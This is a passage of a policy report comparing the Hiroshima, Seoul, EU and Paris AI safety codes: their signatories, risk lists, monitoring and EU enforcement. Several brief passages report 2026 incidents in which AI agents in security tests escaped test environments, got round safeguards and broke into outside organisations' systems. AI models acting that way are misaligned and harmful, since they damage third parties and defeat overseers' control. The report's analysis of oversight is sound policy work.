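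Industry groups were still dissatisfied. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's European office said the final text was too prescriptive and went beyond the AI Act, although it acknowledged that the experts had streamlined the safety measures. The lawmakers, by contrast, complained that the code narrowed the Act.

On the whole, the provisions on catastrophic risk seem to have been weakened less than the rest. A source working on AI governance told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to" their resistance on copyright. Copyright rules affect the data that every model needs. On safety, several of the largest developers already had frameworks and were testing for biological and cyber risks, so the experts were asking them to do more of something they had accepted in principle.

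### Who signed the EU code?

Kroet (2025) counted about 26 companies among the first signatories on 1 August 2025. In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter. At least some of the companies that left were small. Accexible, for example, was on the list in April 2026 but not in September. All the large companies that Kroet named, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, were still listed.

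Comparing the September list with the Seoul and Paris signatories shows how far the codes overlap:

| Position on the EU code | Other codes signed | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in full | Seoul and Paris | Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| Signed in full | Seoul | Amazon, Google, IBM |
| Signed in full | Paris | Black Forest Labs, Domyn |
| Signed in full | Neither | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Bria AI, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |
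| Signed the safety chapter only | Seoul | xAI |
| Not signed | Seoul | 01.ai, G42, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta, MiniMax, Naver, Nvidia, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |
| Not signed | Paris | Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia |

The total of 21 is a poor measure of commitment on catastrophic risk, because the safety chapter does not currently apply to many of these companies. The most important signatures here are from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and a few other large developers, along with xAI.

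xAI announced its partial signature on 31 July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). TechInformed reported that the company accused the rest of the code of "overreach". Its choice fits the pattern of the drafting, in which copyright provoked more resistance than safety did.

Meta rejected the whole code. In a statement on 18 July 2025, Kaplan said that the code introduced "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also argued that it would slow the development of frontier models in Europe and hurt European companies that build products on them. Kroet reports the statement in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

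Kaplan's first reason is less convincing than the others, because signing gives a company more legal certainty. Meta may still have preferred to justify its own methods rather than promise specific measures it considered unnecessary. His claim about scope is more serious, since a code meant to explain a law should not add duties to it. But the experts had to turn a general legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risk into specific steps, and it is often unclear whether a step explains the duty or extends it. Meta had also announced in February that it would not sign the draft then under discussion, so its objections were not only to the final text.

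No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories to the EU code, as TechInformed noted, and none was on the September 2026 list. Chinese developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU must still comply with the AI Act. Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai promised at the Seoul summit to set thresholds for severe risks, but they have not joined the EU code's procedure for explaining those thresholds to the AI Office.

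## How do the codes rank catastrophic risks against present harms?

None of the four codes explicitly ranks risks, but their priorities can be inferred from which risks developers must assess, which they may set aside and which the text omits. The G7's Hiroshima code lists weapons and discrimination side by side, while the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call concentrate on the most severe risks. The EU code requires developers to assess four risks and leaves the rest largely to each company's judgement.

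### Nine risks in four codes

In this table, "must be assessed" means a developer cannot skip the risk. "Should be considered" means the text names the risk but leaves room to decide that it doesn't apply or, in the Paris Call, that it belongs in a framework the signatories have yet to write.

| Risk | Hiroshima | Seoul | EU code | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Should be considered | Not named | Must be assessed | Should be considered |
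| Cyber offence | Should be considered | Not named | Must be assessed | Should be considered |
| Loss of control | Should be considered (self-replication only) | Not named | Must be assessed | Should be considered |
| Manipulation | Should be considered (in research only) | Not named | Must be assessed | Not named |
| Discrimination | Should be considered | Not named | Should be considered | Not named |
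| Privacy | Should be considered | Not named | Should be considered | Not named |
| Disinformation | Should be considered | Not named | Should be considered | Not named |
| Harm to health and safety | Should be considered | Not named | Should be considered | Not named |
| Environment | Should be considered (in research only) | Not named | Should be considered | Not named |

The Hiroshima code applies the same qualifier, "as appropriate", to nuclear weapons and to biased software. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks come first on its list of risks to test for, but the G7 does not treat the order as a ranking. The reporting duty gives more attention to present harms. Its examples of what a public report should discuss are bias, discrimination, privacy and fairness, and they do not include weapons.

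The Seoul column is empty because the companies wrote only about "severe risks". In the text that AGORA reproduces, they come closest to addressing a present harm when they promise to prioritise research on "societal risks". Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reports that ministers at the same summit gave examples of severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, but also thought it imperative to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks".

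The Seoul text does not prevent a company from setting a threshold for discrimination. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that tests AI models, describes the companies' thresholds as covering risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research. The companies therefore interpret "severe" much as the ministers did.

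The Paris Call names three of the nine risks, the ones most likely to kill many people or to go uncorrected. It omits manipulation, a risk the EU code requires developers to address.

The EU's lower tier is longer than the table shows. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the final text of the chapter, also lists economic security, non-human welfare, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Companies "will draw upon" these examples when they compile their list of possible risks, so they can't ignore them, but they may still decide that a listed risk is not systemic.

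Suppose thousands of employers use hiring tools built on one frontier model, and the model marks down women. Its developer has to consider discrimination when it compiles its list of risks. It then decides whether the risk is systemic, which requires the risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Because small and old models discriminate too, the developer can conclude that the risk doesn't meet this condition and drop it. The developer could not drop biological weapons at that step, even if the model seemed to know very little biology.

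If the developer decides that the risk of discrimination is systemic, it must analyse that risk in full. It must define measurable tiers of danger for the four compulsory risks, but for discrimination it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

One form of discrimination does fall in the compulsory tier, because the definition of harmful manipulation includes exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics, such as religion or disability. A model that helped fraudsters tailor their approach to disabled people could therefore fall in this tier, while one that rejected disabled job applicants might not.

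### How discrimination left the EU's compulsory list

The first draft of the EU code, published in November 2024, had a section called "Taxonomy of systemic risks", according to COMMUNIA's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024). It listed six risks that companies were to treat as systemic: cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, the automation of AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The second draft, a month later, still required companies to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk.

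The third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025, moved it to a list of further risks that companies could consider. The main commitment also gave companies more discretion by letting them select the systemic risks "significant enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation".

The final text of July 2025 did not restore discrimination to the compulsory list, but it tightened the process for risks outside it. Companies must now follow a set procedure, starting from five types of risk that include risks to fundamental rights. They must consider serious incidents, what they learn after release and relevant information from the AI Office. If complaints showed that a model was treating one ethnic group badly across many products, the developer would have to consider that evidence, although it could still decide that the risk was not systemic.

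Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, wrote that the drafters had "seesawed" on the definition of systemic risk. The word describes their treatment of rights better than their treatment of weapons risks, which were compulsory throughout the drafting.

Google and Microsoft had asked the drafters to remove discrimination from the compulsory list, while the 5Rights Foundation criticised the third draft's treatment of fundamental rights. The drafters published only general reasons for leaving discrimination out. The final chapter bases the four compulsory risks partly on "international approaches" and cites recital 110 of the AI Act. But that recital borrows much of the Hiroshima list, including harmful bias and discrimination, so it is an awkward source to cite for the omission.

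The chairs' closing statement, which accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, offers a better reason, although it doesn't mention discrimination. The chairs argued that the core of the legal definition is a risk "specific to" the most advanced capabilities, and they drafted the chapter assuming it would bind only 5 to 15 companies. Discrimination fits that definition poorly because less advanced systems can also discriminate. In the 2010s, long before today's frontier models, Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down women.

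The same reasoning did not keep every catastrophic risk on the compulsory list. The drafters also removed the separate entry for the automation of AI research, which now appears only as a possible source of risk and a possible cause of loss of control. They therefore cut both catastrophic risks and present harms from the list, though they demoted discrimination further.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi and back

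Governments' summit statements have changed emphasis more sharply than the codes have. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, countries warned of deliberate misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". In Seoul six months later, ministers planned to set shared thresholds for severe risks.

The Paris summit of February 2025 turned to other subjects. Anne Bouverot, the French president's envoy, told AFP beforehand that France did not want to spend its time talking only about risks, according to Swissinfo's *Medo de perder o controle da IA preocupa especialistas*. The summit's declaration set priorities such as access to AI, jobs, energy use and avoiding market concentration (Prime Minister's Office, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025). It mentioned safety mostly in long lists, alongside items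 such as gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025).

Transformer's *Leaked* criticised a draft of the declaration for failing to build on the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul. In the final version, the signatories commend the two summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there" (Digital Watch, *AI Action Summit*), but they add nothing to those commitments.

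It is less clear whether present harms gained from the change. An analysis published by the digital trade partnership eTrade for all argued that the declaration gave more weight to short-term risks, including those to jobs and consumer protection. Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* welcomed the declaration's reference to information integrity but found no concrete measures to support it. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, described catastrophic risk as "excised" and discussion of current harms as "notably muted". Organisations that wanted to present work on security threats or company safety frameworks had to hire rooms in hotels around Paris. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* gives the simplest explanation, that the summit had moved from safety to AI adoption.

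The New Delhi summit continued in this direction in February 2026. Its declaration covered access to AI, skills, science, economic growth and energy efficiency, with secure and trusted AI as one of seven themes. Macron opened his speech by describing a Mumbai street vendor who could now take instant digital payments, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026).

In the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, companies agreed to share anonymised information about how people use AI, so that governments can better understand its effects on jobs and skills, and to improve testing across languages and cultures. Neither promise sets a threshold for severe risk or includes a duty to stop. The promises that companies had signed earlier at Seoul still applied, but the New Delhi commitments did not strengthen them.

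Emphasis on catastrophe returned that autumn, after AI agents had broken into outside organisations. Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, reports that 20 countries issued a joint statement during the UN General Assembly in September. The countries warned that capable systems had got round testing safeguards and gained access to real-world systems. They called on states to explore an institution that could respond when models crossed capability thresholds. The statement appears to be the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" mentioned in a British and Canadian announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). The Paris Call followed in November. France had hosted both Paris meetings, so its emphasis had shifted within 21 months.

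### Does catastrophe draw attention from people being hurt now?

Critics of focusing on catastrophic risk argue that the harms are speculative and that discussing them takes attention from people AI is already hurting. In 2023, Lewis Liu, who ran the machine learning company Eigen Technologies, was among those who thought the fears at Bletchley were overblown, according to TNW's *World first AI safety deal exposes agenda set in Silicon Valley*.

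The criticism that catastrophic risks are speculative now applies to some of them more than others. AI agents have already carried out cyberattacks, so that risk is both a present harm and a possible catastrophe. A pandemic caused with a model's help is still a forecast, based mostly on tests of what models know and how much they help novices. The forecast may be good, but present harms, such as a person being refused a job because of a biased model, can be shown without one.

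The claim about attention is easier to test, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did so in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about the public but little evidence about officials, who have to decide what goes into a text and which staff work on it.

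The summits provide weaker and mixed evidence about officials. Information integrity gained a place at the 2025 Paris summit as catastrophic risk became less prominent, as one would expect if the two compete. But RUSI's account suggests that enthusiasm for adopting AI displaced both.

Catastrophic risks and present harms are more likely to compete for staff time inside a regulator. The chairs of the EU code wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people because it had too few for its work. An official who spends a month examining a company's tests for biological risk cannot spend that month on bias, and a compulsory list of risks shows the official where to begin.

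Florian Martin-Bariteau, the Ottawa law professor who criticised the Paris Call, pointed to a present harm when he told Global News to "go talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge" about voluntary standards. A mass shooting took place in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, months after OpenAI had banned the attacker's account without telling the police. But his complaint was the lack of regulators, which adding more harms to a code would not fix.

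Attention to one kind of harm can also serve as an excuse for doing little about the other. When reporters asked Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether his country was leading international efforts on frontier AI, he cited domestic legislation, including proposed rules for chatbots, and $150 million for Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI. Canada was working on both problems, but the domestic chatbot rules were not relevant to a question about international efforts on frontier AI.

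### Would a longer list weaken the codes?

People who favour a short list argue that catastrophic risks deserve priority because nobody can repair the damage. If a code gives twenty risks equal weight, a company can work on the easiest ones and still report progress.

The Hiroshima code is open to this objection. A developer could test thoroughly for bias, ask its model a few questions about pathogens and describe both efforts as "appropriate". Much of the problem comes from the code's wording rather than the length of its list. A long list could prevent this by setting a firm minimum for each item, and the Paris Call's list sets no minimum even though it is short.

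The EU's compulsory tier does not follow the argument exactly either. It includes harmful manipulation, although a society can often recover from a deceptive campaign. The drafters seem to have chosen risks that grow with a model's capabilities, and some of these risks are also irreversible.

A short list of risks may help rivals agree. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, published by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, finds that American and Chinese officials use different vocabulary and incompatible laws but share an underlying worry about the gravest dangers. However, neither country signed the Paris Call, which lists three grave risks, and both endorsed the much broader New Delhi declaration. Governments may find it easier to sign a text about skills and growth because it would constrain fewer of their plans.

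The other argument for a short list is that existing laws already deal with discrimination and privacy. This argument is strongest in the EU, which has a general data protection law, rules against discrimination and separate duties in the AI Act for high-risk uses such as hiring. According to the safety chapter, other EU laws complement it. A chapter written for 5 to 15 companies would in any case leave out most of the biased software that employers use.

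The argument that existing law covers present harms is weaker outside Europe. The Hiroshima code is for developers worldwide, and when the G7 adopted it, the United States had no general federal privacy law. Even in Europe, a rejected job applicant may not know that a model was involved. The employer may not know that the fault came from the model, and only the developer can correct it for every employer at once.

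Existing laws also cover catastrophe in a sense, since making biological weapons and breaking into power grids are crimes. But those laws are inadequate because punishment comes too late to prevent the harm. This justifies giving developers the strictest pre-release duties for irreversible risks, but not leaving discrimination out of a code altogether.

### Can the same duties serve both?

Some duties address both catastrophic risks and present harms, which reduces the need to choose between them. The EU code's incident reporting duties, for example, cover individual deaths and breaches of rights as well as blackouts, and they apply whether or not the company had listed the risk beforehand. If a model contributed to a suicide, its developer would have to report the death and investigate which safeguards had failed.

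The deadlines still reflect the priorities, since they are much shorter for irreversible disruption of infrastructure than for a breach of rights. But a company can use the same staff, records and complaint channels for both kinds of incident. If it looks for patterns in minor incidents, it may also notice a dangerous weakness before anyone exploits it.

At New Delhi, companies promised to test AI across languages, mainly to make it work better for more people. Such testing can also help guard against catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from an industry body of leading developers, cites evidence that safety can get worse outside English. The cause might be the model, the filters around it or both, so the Forum recommends testing the two separately. A filter that misses a request for weapons advice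 in Hindi may also miss threats or abuse in Hindi.

The overlap is smaller for other duties. Testing whether novices can make a pathogen and auditing a model's hiring decisions require different experts and separate budgets, and neither provides evidence about the other risk. Protecting a model's weights does a lot to keep dangerous capabilities from thieves, but it does not reduce the model's bias against job applicants.

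Thresholds are the hardest duty to apply to both catastrophic risks and present harms. A company can reasonably promise not to release a model that would let an amateur cause a pandemic, but if it promised not to release any model with measurable bias, it would never release anything. For discrimination, a more useful duty would be to measure the bias, publish the results and reduce the bias over time. The Hiroshima code already includes most of this in its reporting and data provisions, but the EU's safety chapter requires it only if the developer decides that the risk is systemic.

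## How are the codes monitored and enforced?

Only the EU code has a regulator, which can demand information, keep a model off the market and fine its developer. Organisations that report under the Hiroshima code fill in a public questionnaire, but nobody verifies their answers. The Seoul commitments depend on companies publishing their own rules, and the Paris Call has no monitoring.

| Code | What a developer has to produce | Who checks it | Penalty for breaking a promise |
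|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Nothing yet, because signatories still have to agree on a format | Nobody | None |
| Seoul commitments | A published safety framework | Anyone who reads it | Bad publicity |
| Hiroshima code | A yearly report, if the organisation chooses to take part | The OECD, for completeness but not for accuracy | Removal from an OECD web page |
| EU code | A safety framework, model reports and incident reports | The AI Office | None under the code itself; fines and market restrictions for breaching the AI Act |

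### No outside monitor: Paris and Seoul

The Paris Call names nobody to follow up on the signatories' promises and sets no deadlines or penalties. It does not assign the international network of government testing institutes to check whether companies keep them. The promises could still gain force through national law. If Canada set a binding safety standard for frontier models, a company that ignored it would face penalties under Canadian law, whether or not it had signed the declaration.

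The promise of secure channels for whistleblowers will be the easiest to check, since a government either has such a channel or doesn't. Finland, France and the Netherlands already share the whistleblower tool that the EU's AI Office opened in August 2026. Bahrain, Canada and Norway will probably need their own.

At Seoul, companies agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the February 2025 summit. After that, the commitments rely on public pressure. Journalists, researchers and customers can read a framework, compare it with those of other developers and complain if the company ignores it. For example, if a company promises to test whether each new model could help with biological weapons, then releases one without mentioning the test, an attentive reader can notice the omission.

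Public pressure works only on conduct that outsiders can see. If an unreleased model crosses a threshold and managers continue anyway, nobody outside the company will know unless an employee discloses it. Even when a company breaks a promise publicly, as some did by missing the deadline for publishing their frameworks, the only penalty is embarrassment. The British and South Korean governments are not required to review the frameworks, and the commitments include no procedure for removing a signatory.

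### The OECD questionnaire

In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring how organisations apply the Hiroshima code, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD responded with a voluntary questionnaire, which opened on 7 February 2025.

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections, and organisations answered nearly all of them in their own words. They explained how they classify risks, how they test whether a system is fit to leave development, how they protect unreleased weights and whether they have a programme to detect insider threats. The questions followed the code's eleven actions closely but did not mention thresholds or weapons, so a developer could answer all of them without discussing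 biological risk.

By 1 May 2026, 25 organisations had submitted reports, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists them in a guide for newcomers. Nine were Japanese and seven were American, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The rest included Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Meta, xAI and all the Chinese developers were absent. Only a few of the 25 train frontier models, so the number of organisations is a poor measure of how much of the catastrophic risk the reports cover.

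The OECD publishes each report in full but does little to check it. Under the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that the reporting organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that the links work. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The organisation attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and it must renew the report every year.

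In return, the OECD displays the organisation's name and logo on its website, with a warning that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. It may remove an organisation that lets its report lapse, gives inaccurate information or acts out of line with what it reported. OECD staff don't check the answers, so they would probably learn of a false one only from a journalist, a rival or an employee. Because the rules reward honesty more than safety, the OECD could remove a company for exaggerating its good tests but would have no obvious ground for removing one that truthfully reported having no tests for dangerous capabilities.

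The OECD estimates that the questionnaire takes three to four hours to complete. A company could assemble answers from existing documents in that time, but could not reassess how it handles a dangerous model.

### What changed in May 2026

The OECD launched a second version on 28 May 2026. It kept the seven sections but replaced much of the free text with tick boxes, and it divided participants into those that develop models, those that build applications and those that use them. The OECD (2026) says it aimed to make reporting easier for small and medium-sized companies and to reach beyond the large developers.

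The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* covers catastrophic risk much better than the old form did. Organisations can indicate that they have set capability thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or dangerous autonomy. They must also explain how they decide when severe risks become unreasonable "unless adequately mitigated". That phrase comes from the Seoul commitments, which the OECD cites in a footnote. Companies that signed at Seoul therefore have a second place to publish their thresholds, which they have to revisit every year. An organisation without thresholds can describe its general approach to severe risks instead.

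Developers must also report who has the authority to approve a release, what evidence that person needs, and whether government safety institutes take part in outside testing. Other questions cover how developers isolate test environments, limit internet access during tests and interrupt an AI agent. The OECD added these questions about two months before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests. Developers can answer "Not currently implemented" when asked about controls for agents.

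Tick boxes make reports easier to compare, but they hide differences in quality. Two companies can both tick "Independent third-party red teaming" even if one lets outsiders test a single model for two days and the other gives them a month with every model. The remaining written answers may reveal the difference if the companies choose to go into detail.

At the launch, 57 organisations had pledged to use the new form, according to the Japanese ministry. The OECD's list (2026) includes Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and the online retailer Zalando. Reports from companies like RATP and Zalando may well help their customers, but a retailer is unlikely to train a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Including such companies therefore does more to address ordinary harms than catastrophic ones.

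G7 digital ministers welcomed the revised form at their meeting in Paris. Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI* reports that France also planned talks on making different risk assessment frameworks easier to compare. But the texts from the G7 leaders' meeting in Évian, less than three weeks later, did not mention the Hiroshima process (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The OECD can continue without a mention from the leaders, but its only penalty is delisting, so leaders' attention is one of the few things that might persuade a reluctant company to report.

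### How a voluntary code gains legal force

The EU code gets its force from two articles of the AI Act. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

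These duties are binding but general. For example, Article 55 does not specify how long an evaluation should last or who should conduct it. The code fills in such details, and a signatory can rely on it to show that it complies with the law, until a European technical standard takes over that role. A company that has not signed must show that it complies by other adequate means, which the Commission assesses.

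Suppose two developers, only one of which has signed the code, release models that can guide a novice through a break-in. The signatory can point to its risk tiers, outside evaluators and model report, and officials will mostly check whether it did what the code describes. The other developer may have tested its model just as well, but it first has to persuade officials that its method satisfies Article 55, and they will probably judge that method against the code anyway.

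Signing also affects how closely officials watch a company. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that the Commission promises signatories more trust in its guidelines, while companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information and must answer in greater detail. Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine, which should help a signatory that has made a serious effort to keep them.

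The code is not binding, even on its signatories. If a signatory gives outside evaluators 10 business days instead of the 20 that the code describes as appropriate, the Commission cannot fine it for that alone. The Commission would have to show that the company had breached the Act, perhaps because the shorter test was too weak to count as a proper evaluation. A signatory that follows every step has strong evidence of compliance but no immunity. Under the Act, only companies that follow a harmonised European standard get a formal presumption of compliance.

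### The Commission's powers

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can act against any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Christoph describes its powers as a sequence that starts with questions and can end with a model's removal from the market.

If a company's report on a new model contains surprisingly little about cyberattacks, for example, the AI Office can use Article 91 of the EU AI Act to request the test results and any other documents it needs to judge whether the company has complied. The request must include its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Officials may talk to the company informally first.

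If the answers are not enough, or if the AI Office's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, officials can evaluate the model themselves under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do it. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, officials can demand access to the source code, the weights and the computers that run the model, and can ask for every level of access that the company gives its own employees. They can also specify how fast the model must respond, so that a company cannot hinder the tests with a slow connection.

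The Commission may also order the company to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This is sensible because a company that could watch the tests might prepare its next model for those questions, and the results would be poor evidence of what the model could do in an attack.

Suppose the evaluators in the example find that the model can break into a power grid operator's network. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the company to comply with its duties or reduce the risk, and in the most serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company can offer commitments, such as limiting the model to vetted security firms. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often settle by promising to change their behaviour.

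The usual procedure could take months, so the implementing regulation includes a faster route. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and the evidence suggests at first sight that a company has broken the law, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. This is probably the most useful enforcement tool in the four codes against catastrophe, because it can take effect before the harm occurs.

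### How large is the fine?

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company in the example, the sum is:

0.03 × €50 billion = €1.5 billion

The fixed amount of €15 million matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because above that level 3% of turnover is higher. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could therefore face a fine of 15% of its turnover. This makes sense for frontier AI, since a fairly small company can build a dangerous model.

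A company can be fined for breaching its duties intentionally or negligently, refusing an evaluation or ignoring a required measure. According to Mondaq, the same maximum fine applies to a company that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer. Without that rule, a company might withhold information because the penalty for doing so would be smaller than the penalty for the breach it was hiding.

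Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to reply in writing, and let it see the evidence. The fine also depends on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so it may be less than the €1.5 billion maximum.

Losing the European market could cost a large developer more than the fine. If the example company made a fifth of its sales in the EU and all of those sales depended on the model, withdrawing the model for a year would cost it €10 billion in revenue. Withdrawal would also reduce the danger directly, but only partly, because people elsewhere could still use the model to attack targets in Europe.

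The Commission has been willing to fine large American companies under its other digital laws. In July it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). AI fines would also be politically difficult, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

The European Commission currently prefers dialogue to formal enforcement. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it describes "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials and companies discuss how to improve risk assessment, as its "first tool of choice". It had held these dialogues during the first year and planned to intensify them. The formal powers are for cases in which the dialogues are not sufficient.

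### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents model providers and dealt with the AI Office on their behalf, so his date is probably right for at least some of the requests. The later date may reflect a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, published on the weekend of 29 and 30 August. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

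In the safety requests, officials asked companies how they protect their models, use independent outside evaluators and monitor models already on the market. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The other requests concerned copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that these went to companies that had not published the required summaries and had stayed out of the informal dialogues.

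The safety questions cover some of the code's more demanding provisions. For example, the AI Office asks about outside evaluators, so it can find out how many companies rely on the exemption for those that search for evaluators but fail to appoint any.

The Commission did not publish a list of recipients, but dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that in October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic and mentioned several Chinese companies. The requests to Chinese developers show that the law covers companies that the code does not.

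In November, Virkkunen said that the companies had replied to the first safety questions and that the AI Office was analysing the answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). By early December the requests had led to no publicly announced finding, corrective measure or fine. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings over that summer's incidents, possibly before the end of the month.

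Christoph had argued in May that the AI Office should question all the code's signatories early, before gaps in their compliance became accepted practice, rather than wait for something to go wrong. The requests were broad and came within weeks, but by then AI agents had already attacked outside organisations. His comparison with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that a slow start need not mean failure. The Commission opened its first case under that law within months. The early cases brought no fines in their first year, but he found that platforms began to take the rules more seriously.

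### Does the AI Office have enough people?

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about two to seven people for each of the 5 to 15 companies the safety chapter's drafters had in mind. A large developer may release several frontier models a year, each with a long report. The same staff may also have to run evaluations and read incident reports.

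Christoph calls the AI Office "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate" and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The figures may not cover the same jobs, but even the 100 safety staff the code's chairs wanted would be almost three times the size of the present unit. Recent amendments to the AI Act add to the AI Office's work by making it responsible for many applications that companies build on their own models.

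Money alone may not solve the problem, because qualified testers are scarce and many work for the developers or earn fees from them. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with a model provider in at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence but could rule out some of the most experienced testers.

The Commission replies that it has "established the structures and competencies needed" to use its powers, and it can also draw on people outside the unit. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and the appointment of Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. The AI Office has also sought technical help from contractors, including for testing AI agents. Panel members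 can carry out evaluations, but they work part-time, so they are not equivalent to 60 more officials who follow the same companies all year.

The AI Office has also opened three channels for outside information. Employees and others who work with a provider can report possible violations securely through the whistleblower tool. Businesses that build products on another company's model can use a second channel to complain about its provider, including about a failure to reduce systemic risks. The third channel, a complaint tool for the general public, covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises, not the underlying models.

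These channels could partly make up for the staff shortage, because one well-informed tip can save weeks of searching. The AI Office needs sources besides the companies' own reports. Virkkunen acknowledged in November that the office had learned of some incidents from the press, partly because the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

According to etailment, the Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. With its own facilities, even a small unit could examine a few models thoroughly each year, but it would still depend mainly on developers' reports to choose them well.

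## What did the codes do when AI agents attacked outside organisations in 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents in security tests had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had signed the Seoul commitments and the EU code, and both report under the Hiroshima code. Under all three codes, they were expected to guard against such dangers, but only the EU code specified a regulator to notify and a deadline. European officials and lawyers now disagree about whether the law behind that code covers a model still in testing.

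### The attacks

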